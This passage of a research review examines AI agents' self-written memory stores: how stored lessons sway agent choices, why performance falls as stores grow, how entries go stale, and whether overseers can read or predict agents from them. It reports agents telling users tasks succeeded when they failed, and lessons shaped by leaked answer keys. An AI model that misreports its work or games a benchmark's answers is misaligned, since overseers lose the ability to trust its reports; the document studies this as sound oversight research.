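Suppose the research agent would start at a learning rate of 0.0003 even without its lesson. It still chooses 0.0003 if someone replaces the lesson with symbols, but it may well choose 0.0001 if someone changes the number in the lesson to 0.0001. The agent seems to ignore the lesson in the first test and follow it in the second, although it may have read the lesson carefully both times.

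A difference in how the studies tested agents could reconcile much of the evidence. Zhao and colleagues mostly removed information, so the agent could fall back on its habits. *The Compliance Trap* added instructions that conflicted with those habits. On tasks where an agent had no firm strategy, it adopted wrong guidance 25 to 41 percentage points more often than helpful guidance. The researchers' explanation is that helpful guidance often repeated what the agent would have done anyway, while wrong guidance always recommended something new. None of these studies ran both kinds of test on the same lessons, so the reconciliation is still partly conjecture.

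Of the other explanations, the best supported is that notes have more effect when the agent needs the information in them. The largest effects came from notes about purchases the agent could no longer see and from values it could rarely find, and the smallest came from advice on questions it could mostly answer alone. However, these comparisons are across studies that used different models and prompts.

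Specific wording probably matters too. "Open My Reviews in the dashboard" names an action, whereas advice to refine a search leaves the agent to decide how. But the more specific guidance in these experiments also came from better-informed writers and contained newer information, so the effect of wording alone is unknown.

Training may teach an agent to use its notes. As Luo and colleagues trained their agent, the share of runs in which it chose to save a fact, later retrieved it and used it rose from 8.0% to 20.9%. But they swapped the notes only for the trained agent, so the experiment doesn't show that training made it more dependent on them. The models in *The Compliance Trap* followed the guidance without special training to do so, so an agent doesn't need such training to act on stored text.

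When the agent sees guidance affects how much it helps or harms. For Qwen3.5-27B on WebArena, wrong guidance did more damage when the agent saw it at every step than when it saw it only at the first. Helpful guidance raised success from 40.3% to 41.6% when it was always present, but to 50.6% when the agent received it only on a second attempt after failing. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempt. On MemTrapBench, moving the guidance within the prompt, from the opening instructions to the end of each page description, changed the harm by at most half a point.

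An overseer could test a particular lesson directly by editing or removing it. For the learning-rate lesson, the overseer could run the agent 20 times with the original text, 20 times with a different number and 20 times without the lesson. This takes fairly little compute because each run can stop as soon as the agent chooses a learning rate, before it trains a network. If editing the number changes the choice but removing the lesson doesn't, the agent follows the lesson but would make the same choice without it. If both change the choice, the choice depends on the lesson. If neither does, the lesson probably has little influence on this decision.

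The same test is harder to run on a lesson such as "distrust small improvements", because the lesson contains no number to edit and its effect might appear only many steps later, when the agent decides whether to repeat an experiment.

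## What happens to performance as the store grows?

ReasoningBank writes up to three lessons after every task, so it soon has hundreds. A store that helps when small may not help at that size. *Hippo* includes one of the few experiments that follow the same stores as they grow.

### A rise, then a fall

GPT-5.6 Sol worked through 400 coding tasks in a fixed order, adding to its store as it went. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark with longer tasks. At several points, the researchers froze the store and tested the agent on the first 50 tasks of the run and on 50 tasks it never learned from.

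The agent at first did better with Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines, and with ReasoningBank than it did without memory. But as the stores grew, its success rate fell below the no-memory baseline on both sets of tasks, and sooner on the unseen ones. The researchers ran the same test on their own system, Hippo, which merges and deletes entries, and on a version that only adds them.

| Design, after 400 tasks | Entries in the store | Success on the first 50 tasks | Success on 50 unseen tasks |
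|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 270 | 62% at most | 60% at most |
| ReasoningBank | 665 | 62% at most | 60% at most |
| Hippo, adding only | Not stated | 72% | 66% |
| Hippo | 83 | 86% | 82% |

Hippo beat the better of the first two designs by 24 points on the early tasks and 22 on the unseen ones, and the limits for both designs follow from those margins.

A developer who tested either of the older designs early in the run would have concluded that it helped. To notice the decline, the developer would have had to keep comparing the design with an agent that had no memory as the store grew.

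This result comes from one run with one order of tasks, and a different order might move the decline or weaken it. The tests were also small. If each agent attempted each task once, two equally good agents that solve about 75% of tasks could differ by 17 points by chance. Hippo's lead over the older designs is larger than that, but its lead over the version of Hippo that only adds entries is slightly smaller. The researchers who ran the tests also designed Hippo, which performed best.

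### How Hippo writes and merges lessons

Hippo's agent attempts each task eight times in parallel, with the same model and the same retrieved lesson. The model then judges each attempt. It looks for failures and for flukes, which are attempts that got the right result through faulty or unfinished work, and it writes a short reflection on each. Next, it compares all eight attempts and writes one candidate lesson:

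- If most attempts succeeded, it turns the errors in the others into warnings.
- If only a few succeeded, it looks for the decisions that made the difference.
- If half succeeded, it records both a strategy that worked and a trap to avoid.
- If none succeeded, it summarizes the failures and may recommend only actions that the reflections and diagnoses support.
- If all eight succeeded for good reasons, it writes nothing.

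On WebArena, the judge marked 412 of 7,937 accepted attempts as flukes. The agent gave no final answer in 345 of these, and the benchmark accepted many of those because the expected answer was "N/A". Two people checked a sample of the judge's labels and agreed with the judge in 94% of the clear cases.

In an earlier version of Hippo, a fluke became a bad lesson. The task was to list repositories with more than 100 stars, and the expected answer was "N/A". The system stored the advice to return "N/A" if no repository had enough stars. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this advice and returned "N/A" in all 24 attempts, although each task had a real answer. A later version stored a procedure for sorting the repositories by stars, and all 24 attempts succeeded. That version excluded flukes, but it also stopped showing the expected answer to the model that writes the lessons, so either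 change could have caused the improvement.

In the last step, consolidation, the system looks up stored entries that resemble the candidate lesson and discards the candidate if it is a duplicate. If the candidate overlaps or conflicts with an old entry, the system writes a replacement that specifies when the advice applies, then deletes the old one. All other entries keep their exact wording. The system could merge the two lessons about a learning rate of 0.001 into one entry, "Start at 0.0003 unless the rate rises gradually."

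Hippo also writes such conditions when its reflections conflict. In one case, the agent had to find the customer with the most completed orders. Some reflections recommended the shop's order-count report, while another recommended filtering the list of orders. The resulting lesson was to use the list whenever a question is about orders with a particular status, because the report can't filter by status. On a similar question, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts with this lesson and in two of eight without memory.

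### How much the maintenance rule matters

The researchers also varied how Hippo writes and updates its lessons on WebArena, again with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| How the system writes lessons | How the store changes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No store | None | 64.2% |
| A separate summary of each attempt | Adds entries only | 61.3% |
| A comparison of eight attempts | Adds entries only | 70.1% |
| A comparison of eight attempts | The model may rewrite, merge or delete any entry it sees | 54.6% |
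| A comparison of eight attempts | Adds replacements and deletes what they replace | 72.9% |

Comparing attempts added 8.8 points, while consolidation added 2.8. With free rewriting, the agent scored almost ten points lower than with no store. The researchers don't establish why, but the result is consistent with context collapse, since each rewrite can lose detail. Hippo's rule also lets the model change old advice, but only by replacing whole entries.

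Consolidation made a larger difference in the coding run, at 14 to 16 points. Store size may explain this. On WebArena, the agent chose only among lessons from the same website, and the system wrote new lessons at most 103 times for any one site, so old entries had less opportunity to interfere. But the two benchmarks also differ in many other ways.

On WebArena as a whole, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory changed GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate by only 0.2 points in either direction. Hippo raised the success rates of both GPT-5.6 Sol and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 by 8.7 points. This is evidence against the idea that strong agents have little to gain from a store.

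However, Hippo needs eight attempts at every task it learns from, and making eight attempts helps even without memory. On four of the five WebArena sites, the agent without memory succeeded in 64.3% of attempts but solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Hippo averages 71.8% per attempt on those four sites. Someone who can make eight attempts and recognize a success would therefore do slightly better by retrying without memory than by making one attempt with Hippo's store.

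The researchers argue that a self-improving method should have to beat direct retries under the same conditions. These figures don't show that Hippo does, because they leave out how many tasks Hippo solved at least once. The coding run is better evidence, since it tested the agent on unseen tasks with a store that was already built.

Lessons could help most on tasks that retrying doesn't solve. Without memory, the agent failed about a quarter of the tasks in all eight attempts, so more retries would probably have achieved little. Some of these failures came from a single misunderstanding. On GitLab, a site for software projects, the agent mistook a link to documentation about inviting team members for the control that invites them. Hippo stored the correct procedure after one success in eight attempts. The agent then succeeded in all 32 attempts at four similar tasks, whereas without memory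 it failed all 32.

Lessons drawn only from failed attempts helped much less. Tasks that received a lesson from eight failed attempts gained 3.3 points on average, compared with 13.0 when a few of the source attempts had succeeded and 23.0 when most had. These tasks may have been harder, but the lessons may also have been worse, because a failure is difficult to diagnose without a success to compare it with.

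Some of Hippo's WebArena lessons also depend on the answer key. The judge sees the expected answer, and its explanations can reveal part of that answer to the model that writes the lessons. After failing a question about food spending, the agent stored a lesson to include each item's share of the shipping charge. On a later question about home decoration, it answered $265.69 instead of $260.69 and was right in all eight attempts. The lesson may describe the benchmark's accounting convention better than what a shopper would mean by the question. ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory also had the expected answers, so the comparison between systems is still fair. On SWE-bench Verified, Hippo's judge saw neither the official result nor the reference solution.

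### Why useful entries get harder to find

The researchers suggest two possible causes for the decline in the coding run. New entries may crowd out useful old ones when the agent searches the store, and the agent may keep retrieving entries that are wrong or too broad. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

A simple calculation shows how crowding could work. Suppose one entry would help with a task, and each of the others has a 1% chance of looking more relevant. If the agent retrieves the top five from a store of n entries, and these chances are independent, then

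P(useful entry retrieved) = P(Binomial(n − 1, 0.01) ≤ 4)

This is more than 99% for 83 entries and about 21% for 665. With 665 entries, the agent would usually miss the one it needs, even if every entry were true and clearly written.

An increase in the number of bad lessons can't by itself explain a decline in performance as the store grows. If a constant share of new lessons is bad, a search of a large store is no more likely to return a bad one than a search of a small store. Something else must make searches return bad lessons more often as the store grows. Bad lessons might be broader and so match more tasks, or an agent that follows a bad lesson might write others like it.

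The evidence on crowding at larger scales comes from collections of skill folders that people share online. Most of these skills are not lessons from an agent's own attempts, but the search problem is similar. *SkillRet* (Kang, Cho and Kim, 2026) tested how well search models find the right skills among 6,006 candidates for 4,392 artificial requests. On a ranking score that reaches 100 when the right skills are always at the top, the best general-purpose model scored 70.3, the best earlier model built for skills scored 73.5, and the paper's own specially trained model scored 86.4.

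Retrieval is much harder when a request needs several skills. One small general-purpose model put the right skill in its top ten for 83.8% of requests that needed one skill. When a request needed three, it found all of them 1.8% of the time. Training on skill searches raised the three-skill rate to 42.1%.

Better search doesn't always raise the success rate, though. Kang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a trained search model for 80 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. The agent succeeded in 65.8% of attempts with retrieved skills and 65.5% without them, although the skills reduced the cost by about 10%.

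Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, studied what happens between finding a skill and using it. They took 84 SkillsBench tasks, each with its own expert-written skills, and made the right skills progressively harder to obtain from a collection of 34,198 skills.

| What the agent has | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert skills, with instructions to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
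| Expert skills, which it may load or ignore | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Expert skills among distracting ones | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Five skills from a search that includes the expert ones | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Five skills from a search without the expert ones | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Claude's score fell by almost eight points when Liu and colleagues added distracting skills, even though the list normally had only five entries. Claude loaded all the expert skills in 49% of runs without distractors and in 31% with them. Crowding can therefore hurt performance even after a search has found the right entry. In the search without expert skills, Qwen scored slightly lower than it did with no skills. A third model, Kimi K2.5, also scored lower, with 19.8% compared to 21.8% with no skills. Both differences are small enough to be noise.

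The researchers also had the agent attempt each task first, then combine the retrieved skills into new ones for that task. This raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the expert skills. Without them, the score barely changed, going from 38.4% to 37.9%. Rewriting can make relevant skills easier to use, but it can't add knowledge that the collection lacks.

A short list seems to help the model choose a lesson. In a separate test of Hippo's retrieval, 363 WebArena tasks had a stored lesson from the same type of task. The model picked such a lesson 47.8% of the time when it saw the whole store and 75.2% of the time when it saw only the five most similar entries. On 389 other tasks without a matching lesson, it picked nothing 62.0% of the time and gave the agent a lesson from a different type of task the other 38%.

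### When a true lesson goes out of date

A lesson can also become false after the agent writes it. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built small calendar, task-list and mail services, then changed one detail at a time without telling the agent. In one case, the calendar's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The tool description in the agent's prompt listed the new name, but the agent used the old one, which had worked before. The service accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored an event without participants. The agent told the user the event was scheduled.

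The agents compared had either no earlier experience of a service, experience of its current version, or experience of a different version. Incomplete documentation might give a priority range of 1 to 4 without showing which end is highest.

| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

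The main reason is that experienced agents stopped checking. They searched the documentation before their first change in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. When the documentation was complete, they reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs.

Agents with more earlier experience did worse after a change. With complete documentation, their success rate fell from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. The earlier tasks were in the agent's conversation, not in a separate store. Xu and colleagues also tested memory files, retrieved notes and skills, using tasks that the agent could rarely complete without them. Outdated experience lowered success by 20 to 30 percentage points in these forms and by 53 points in the conversation. Agents with notes checked the documentation more often, which may be why their success fell less.

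Warning the agent that the service had been updated barely helped, raising success from 46% to 50%. Adding an instruction to the request itself to read the documentation raised success to 99%, but had almost no effect when the documentation was incomplete. In that case, having the agent read back what the service had stored raised success from 23% to 69%, but took more than three times as many model calls as a task with valid experience.

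The services were artificial, and each change affected only one detail, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real software. But the study shows that a store can get worse even if no one adds a bad entry. A note about the "attendees" field was correct when the agent wrote it but became false when the service changed, and nothing in its wording shows this. Comparing the note with the original trajectory would only confirm it, because the trajectory also predates the change.

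### Fewer entries with the same results

If crowding and outdated entries are the problem, a smaller and better maintained store should work better. *SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) compared two ways of building a skill library from 200 spreadsheet tasks. In one, a model decided after each task whether to write a new skill, which produced 69 skills. The other, SkillAxe, could also improve existing skills, and it produced 22. To revise a skill, SkillAxe checks whether it improves the agent's work, whether the agent opens it for the right tasks and follows it, and whether it covers the main ways of solving a task.

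Each library raised the agent's success rate on 50 new tasks from 16.0% to 52.0%, and the agent passed and failed the same tasks with both. Gautam and colleagues accept that the main benefit of maintenance here was "compression, not accuracy". The agent used skills more often with the smaller library (35.8% versus 20.0%), but this didn't raise its score. Sixty-nine skills may be too few for crowding to matter.

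If the 20.0% is the share of test tasks on which the agent opened a skill, it opened one on 10 tasks, yet it solved 18 more tasks than it did without a library. At least eight of the extra successes would then have come on tasks where it opened no skill. Seeing the skills' names and descriptions might have helped the agent solve these, or the conditions might have differed in some other way.

### Choosing what to keep

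| Rule | Example | What happens to a wrong or outdated entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add only | ReasoningBank | It stays, and the agent can retrieve it again | Below no memory by the end of the coding run |
| Rewrite freely | A variant of Hippo | The model may correct it, but may also damage good entries | 54.6% on WebArena, against 64.2% without memory |
| Merge with conditions | Hippo | A replacement with clearer limits can take its place when a new lesson conflicts with it | 72.9% on WebArena |
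| Create, improve or skip | SkillAxe | The system can revise it after testing it on a task | 22 skills did as well as 69 |
| Weight by measured benefit | Live-Evo | Its weight falls when forecasts are worse with it | Average forecast error of 0.14, against 0.19 without lessons |

Live-Evo, the forecasting system described earlier, tests most directly whether entries still help, because it makes every forecast both with and without its lessons. A lesson that stops helping loses weight and becomes harder to retrieve, even if no new lesson contradicts it.

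Over ten weeks and 500 forecasts, Zhang and colleagues saw no decline like the one in the coding run. In their weekly results, the lessons reduced the average error by about 0.05 in the first five weeks and 0.04 in the last five. But the advantage did not grow as the agent gained experience, and it nearly disappeared in the last two weeks. Live-Evo reduced the error by 20.8% with GPT-4.1-mini, the model used in the main tests, but by only 3.0% to 4.5% with three other models. The ten-week test did not include a version that added lessons without weighting or checking them, so the weekly figures can't show whether the rule prevented a decline.

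Hippo and Live-Evo both depend on detecting failed attempts. In the calendar example, the service accepted the faulty request and the agent reported success, so neither rule would correct the outdated note unless someone checked the stored event.

For research agents, these two rules also require repeating whole projects. Adding lessons without testing them takes far less work, but performance fell below the no-memory baseline under that rule in the coding run.

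## Can a person still read the store once it is large?

At the end of the 400-task coding run, ReasoningBank's store held 665 entries in plain English. Anyone could read one in under a minute, but it is much harder to understand the combined advice of all 665 or predict what the agent will do because of them.

### Three levels of reading

"Readable" can describe three different achievements:

- *Reading an entry* means understanding what one lesson recommends and when it applies.
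- *Grasping the store* means knowing what the lessons recommend together, where they conflict and what they don't cover.
- *Predicting the agent* means using the store to work out what the agent will do on a new task.

One of the two lessons about a learning rate of 0.001 warns against it, and the other allows it if the rate rises gradually. Each is easy to read, but a person has to know that both exist and how they fit together to understand the store. Anyone who wants to predict what the agent will do also has to know which lesson the search will return and whether the agent will follow it.

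Claims that written stores are readable usually concern single entries. In a survey of skill libraries, Li calls a method inspectable if people can audit what it stores as text, regardless of how much there is, and almost every method that stores text or code gets this label. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who designed ACE, suggest that experts could delete outdated or incorrect lessons because people can interpret what the lessons say. But their experiments involved no human participants, so they didn't test whether experts could find those lessons.

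### How the work grows

Reading time rises in proportion to the number of entries. Checking for contradictions takes much longer, because any two entries might conflict, and a store of n entries has

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

The table applies this to two stores from the coding run. The times are illustrative and assume 60 words per entry, a reading speed of 200 words per minute and ten seconds to compare two entries.

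| Store | Entries | Time to read once | Pairs | Time to compare every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippo | 83 | 25 minutes | 3,403 | 9.5 hours |
| ReasoningBank | 665 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 220,780 | 613 hours |

With eight times as many entries, reading them all takes eight times as long, and comparing every entry with every other takes 65 times as long. An overseer who has kept up from the start could compare only the new entries with the old ones, but comparing the 666th entry with the 665 before it would still take nearly two hours.

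Software can group entries with similar wording, and a person can look through each group. This would find the two lessons about 0.001, but it would probably miss a conflict between "repeat every measurement four times" and "never spend more than a tenth of the budget on one question", because they share hardly any words. Three entries can also conflict even when any two of them are compatible. For example, an agent might be able to satisfy any two of a total budget, a minimum length for each run and a minimum number of runs, but not all three.

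ACE's playbook for AppWorld shows roughly how long a real store can be. Zhang, Hu and colleagues built one from only 90 training tasks for a cost analysis. The agent read about 24,900 tokens per model call with the playbook, compared with 11,300 without it. Most of the 13,600-token difference is presumably the playbook. At three-quarters of a word per token, the difference is about 10,200 words, or 50 minutes of reading.

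### How readable are the files that developers use now?

Many software projects have an instruction file for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. They mostly describe the project rather than record an agent's own lessons, but they are the closest widely used equivalent. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 2,303 of these files in *Agent READMEs*. Median length ranged from 336 words for OpenAI's Codex to 535 for GitHub Copilot, so most take only a few minutes to read.

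The researchers measured readability with the Flesch Reading Ease score:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

The median scores, where higher means easier to read, were 42 for Claude Code, 44 for Copilot and 51 for Codex, which count as difficult or fairly difficult. However, the scores correlated only weakly (0.19) with the labels of a person who rated 100 files as easy, normal or hard without seeing the scores. Files that scored as easy were mostly lists of short commands, and files that scored as hard often gave the fullest account of the project.

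The formula also doesn't measure meaning. Changing "lower the rate" to "double the rate" in the learning-rate lesson would reverse its advice for when the error climbs without changing the score.

These files also tend to grow. In a sample of 100 later edits, 66 added instructions, 32 changed existing ones and only 19 deleted any. The median edit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15.

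*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 developers about what their coding agents remember. As their instruction files grew, 11 of the developers rarely read them in full and couldn't confirm which rules the agent followed. One opened the memory that Codex had written for itself and found more than a thousand lines, many about the details of carrying out old tasks. Ten typically checked the memory only after something went wrong. Seven had asked the agent to repeat what it remembered, a check that depends on the agent's own account.

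### An experiment on knowing what the agent remembers

Zhang, Li and colleagues then ran an experiment with 132 people, who each worked with a coding agent on two web applications over four sessions. The agent's memory could hold preferences, project facts and lessons. One group had automatic memory, in which the agent wrote up to 50 entries and the person had a summary to read. Another group shared a text file with the agent and could read and edit all of it. The third used MemoSync, which asks the person to approve new entries, lists the entries the agent is about to use and checks afterwards whether the agent followed them.

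After each session, participants saw every stored entry and rated both the entry and how far the agent had applied it. The researchers compared the second rating with a language model's rating of the finished code.

| Group | Stored text matched what the person wanted | Person knew what the agent had stored | Gap between believed and actual use (scale of 1 to 5) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
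| Automatic memory | 77.6% | 87.1% | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Shared file | 66.2% | 76.2% | 0.38 | 51.1% |
| MemoSync | 88.0% | 93.6% | 0.19 | 59.8% |

The people who could read the whole file apparently knew its contents least well. Zhang, Li and colleagues think these readers lost track of the file as it grew. If so, a person with full access to a store can end up understanding it less well than they would from a summary.

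The measure of knowledge is weak, though. The questionnaire listed only entries that the agent had stored and asked how completely and accurately the agent remembered each one. The right answer was always the top rating, so someone who blindly trusted the agent's memory would have scored 100%.

The gap between believed and actual use has a similar problem. The agent applied the entries almost fully in all three groups, so the test was easy. Someone who gave every entry the top rating would have had an average gap of about 0.4 or less, no worse than the results for automatic memory and the shared file. MemoSync's smaller gap may still reflect better knowledge.

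The experiment also covered only about two hours of work per person. None of the studies discussed here measures how well people understand an agent's self-written lessons as a store grows from dozens of entries to hundreds.

### What clear sentences can hide

Learned text that researchers have printed shows how an entry can be easy to read and still mislead. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared ACE with GEPA, a method that learns by rewriting an agent's whole prompt, and they printed the prompt that GEPA produced for AppWorld. Several of its rules present the details of one task as general advice:

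- When organising files by date, put files from March in a folder for Rome, files from April in one for Santorini and the rest in one for Berlin.
- When asking roommates to share a bill, describe the payment as being for the cable bill.
- When changing an alarm, "disable all other enabled alarms except the one being modified".

A reader will notice that the rule about Rome is absurd, but the alarm rule looks reasonable. Presumably it came from a task in which a user asked for the other alarms to be off, but the rule doesn't include its source task, so a reader can't check. An agent that followed the rule when someone wanted to wake up ten minutes later would turn off every other alarm.

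The same prompt is repetitive and leaves out reasons. It recommends the phone app for information about friends and family, and again for finding roommates. It also includes an instruction to check that all roommates have the same home address, without explaining why or what to do if they don't.

AutoSci's page on GPU kernels does give reasons, but the writers of the published paper behind it had already done much of the explaining.

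A worked example in ACE's prompts shows how a lesson can omit a reason given in the diagnosis. An agent had to count a user's playlists, which the music app returns in pages. It read only ten pages and found 10 of the 23 playlists. According to the diagnosis, the agent had set this limit to avoid an infinite loop. The lesson is to keep going until no results remain and never use a fixed number of pages. It doesn't mention infinite loops, so a later reader wouldn't know that the limit had a purpose, and an agent could get stuck if an app never returned an empty page. The designers wrote this example to show the model what a good lesson looks like, so the omission isn't just a model's careless summary.

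Papers mostly print a few entries chosen as illustrations, which makes it hard to estimate how common such faults are in a full store.

### How merging removes doubts and sources

Maintenance can make these problems worse. Suppose the note about the diverged training run changes as the system merges and shortens its entries:

1. "One run at 0.001 diverged at step 400. A corrupted batch of data may have been the cause."
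2. "Runs at 0.001 can diverge."
3. "Keep the learning rate at 0.0003."

Each version is a fair summary of the one before, and the last is the easiest to read. But the last version no longer mentions the doubt about the cause, that there was only one run, or the reason for the advice. An overseer would see a firm rule and have no grounds to question it.

Merging can also make weak evidence look stronger. If the agent wrote two notes about the same run, the merged entry might seem to have two independent sources. To rule this out, a reader needs the entry's *provenance*, a record of which attempts it came from. ACE's counts don't provide this. An entry the agent marked helpful once could have helped on a task very different from the one the reader cares about.

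*Autonomous Research Agents* lists ways a research agent's claim can be unsound. The agent may have compared its method with a weak alternative, relied on a run that nobody can reproduce, invented a citation or picked the best result from many attempts. A one-sentence lesson would look the same in all of these cases. The survey contrasts today's agents with the "robot scientists" of the 2000s, which automated experiments in yeast genetics and logged their hypotheses and provenance in machine-readable form, so people could audit each claim.

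### Does a shorter store lose what the agent needs?

In the MemoSync experiment, people with automatic memory had a store closer to what they wanted than people with a shared file did, but their agents did slightly worse on the tasks. Zhang, Li and colleagues suspect that the summaries and the limit of 50 entries removed details the agent could have reused, such as ways to debug the application. The shared file kept such details but became harder for people to follow. The two groups also differed in how they could edit the memory, so length may not fully explain the results.

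A shorter store doesn't always lower accuracy. On the financial benchmark FiNER, Zhang, Hu and colleagues limited ACE's playbook to 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 tokens, and accuracy was 78.6%, 78.4% and 78.3%. At the reading speed assumed above, a full playbook would take about 40 minutes to read at the lowest limit and more than six hours at the highest. But the playbook may never have reached the higher limits. Accuracy also varied by up to 4.7 points, with no clear pattern, when they changed how similar two entries had to be before the software merged them, so a small loss from shortening would be hard to detect.

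A shorter store may be a worse record of the agent's past decisions, even if the agent performs equally well with it. Suppose the agent abandoned an experiment in March because of a lesson that the system deleted in April. Someone who reads the store in May won't find the reason.

One could instead give the agent all the entries in a long store and show people only a summary, as in the automatic-memory group. This makes the store easier to grasp, but entries missing from the summary can still affect what the agent does.

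### Ways to reduce the reading

An overseer rarely needs the whole store at once. On FiNER, ACE's agent gives its answer along with the identifiers of the entries it considers relevant. An overseer investigating a mistake can start with those entries, although the agent may omit one that influenced its answer.

MemoSync reduces how much a person has to read. Before the agent acts, it shows the entries selected for the next step, six in the paper's main example, with a note on how the agent expects to use each one. Afterwards, a check run in a separate copy of the conversation assesses whether each entry shaped the work, was irrelevant, had no visible effect or was ignored. This check doesn't rely on the agent's own claims, but it runs in the same software as the agent and could repeat the agent's misunderstandings.

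People seem to use these aids. Participants with MemoSync inspected the memory an average of 70 times over the four sessions, compared with seven to nine times in the other groups, and the researchers detected no difference in reported workload. When nine people used it for a week on their own software projects, one developer said it flagged an ignored entry they would otherwise have missed. Some wanted fewer requests for confirmation, so their attention might fade over months of use.

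Better entries help too. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a format in which the model records each key decision from a successful attempt with evidence from the trajectory. Each lesson also states when it applies and when it doesn't, which would have helped with the alarm rule. However, the model has to explain how later events show that a decision was *necessary* for success, and one successful attempt usually can't establish that. The linked evidence is therefore a place for a person to start checking.

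Version history helps with merged and deleted entries. MemoSync keeps a history for each entry and lets people restore archived ones. When it adapts a lesson from one project to another, it shows the original, a general version and the version for the new project, so a person can see what has changed. Li includes provenance and *rollback* (returning to an earlier version) among the ways to govern a skill library. An overseer can also use the history to read only what changed in the past week, though this is enough only if they already understood the rest.

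### A test of whether people can predict the agent

The most direct way to measure a store's readability is to test whether it helps people predict what the agent will do. Researchers could choose a set of decisions, such as which learning rate to start with or whether to repeat an experiment. Some participants would see only the task, while others would also get half an hour to read the store. Everyone would predict the agent's choices, and the researchers would then run the agent several times to see what it chose.

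The group without the store is essential, because people can guess many choices from common sense. The agent's own randomness also limits how well anyone can do. One way to account for both is:

legibility = (accuracy with store − accuracy without store) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy without store)

The best possible accuracy comes from always predicting the agent's most frequent choice. If people are right 50% of the time without the store and 59% with it, and the best possible accuracy is 80%, then legibility is 9/30, or 30%. Repeating the test with 50, 200 and 665 entries, with the same reading time for each, would show whether the store becomes less legible as it grows. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, each group would need to make nearly 400 independent predictions.

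A low score could mean that people misunderstood the store or that the agent didn't follow it. To find out which, the researchers could also ask participants what the store recommends in each case. If participants answer correctly but predict the wrong action, the agent may have ignored the lesson or never retrieved it. Showing some participants only the retrieved entries would help distinguish these two explanations.

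The questions should cover the agent's actions as well as its success. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no detectable gain in correctness from AGENTS.md files across three Python repositories, but one way of supplying the files reduced wasted runs of the full test suite. Someone who had read the file might have predicted that change, but questions about success alone would have missed it.

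None of the studies discussed here includes such a test. The MemoSync experiment comes closest, but its participants saw the results before they judged how the agent had used each entry. MemoSync displays the agent's expected use of each entry before the work begins, so researchers could adapt it by having people write down their own predictions before they see that display.

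## What does an agent learn that its notes leave out?

Someone could understand every entry in a store and still miss part of what the agent learned, because some of it may never have become text. To find out how much is missing, one can give the notes to a fresh copy of the original model, which has none of the agent's experience, and see how much of the improvement it reproduces:

completeness = (fresh copy with notes − fresh copy without notes) / (experienced agent − fresh copy without notes)

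Suppose an agent's success rate has improved from 40% to 70%, and a fresh copy given the agent's notes reaches 61%. The copy has gained 21 of the 30 percentage points, so the notes' completeness is 70%.

If an agent's weights never change and it stores only text, completeness is always 100%, because a fresh copy with the same store and software is the same agent. The notes can still omit much of what happened, such as the failed gradient clipping in the earlier example, but then the agent has lost that knowledge too. Completeness can fall below 100% when the agent also stores what it learned elsewhere, such as in its weights, or when the fresh copy gets the lessons but not the raw trajectories.

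A fresh copy of the agent is also unusually well prepared to read its notes. If the research agent writes "raise the learning rate in the usual way", a copy of the same model probably has the same idea of what is usual, but a different model or a person may not. What the note leaves out resembles what philosophers call *tacit knowledge*, such as knowing how to keep a bicycle upright, which people can't fully put into words.

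### Giving the notes to another model

Giving an agent's store to a different model is therefore a harder test. ExpeL included an early version, in which GPT-3.5 used rules written by GPT-4. Voyager included another, in which its library helped AutoGPT. AutoGPT still did much worse than Voyager, but Voyager did almost as well without the library as with it, so most of the gap had little to do with anything missing from the library.

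Three newer experiments tested different kinds of content. *Learning on the Job* swapped written rules between two models. *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (2026) tested libraries of reusable procedures. *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) studied agents that operate phone apps, and swapped notes on which step usually comes next.

| What the reader received | Writer | Reader | Effect on the reader |
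|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large | From 6.4% to 28.9% |
| Rules | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 | From 24.8% to 31.4% |
| Procedure libraries | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gains of 10.7 to 32.8 points on five tasks |
| Phone procedures | Qwen3-VL 32B | Qwen3-VL 8B | Gain of 4.8 points |
| Phone procedures | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3-VL 8B | Gain of 2.2 points |

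If an agent does better after reading stored notes, the notes must have contained something useful, unless any extra text would have helped. Wu and colleagues tested that possibility with random notes from other apps, which lowered success by about 1.6 points, and with shuffled notes, which left it within 1.1 points of the agent without notes.

A failure to improve is harder to interpret. While building its store, Sonnet solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved alone. With Sonnet's rules, Mistral succeeded in about 31% of its attempts at these tasks. In the failed attempts, the rules may have left out something Sonnet knew, or Mistral may have been unable to carry them out. Sonnet may also have solved some of these tasks without needing its rules.

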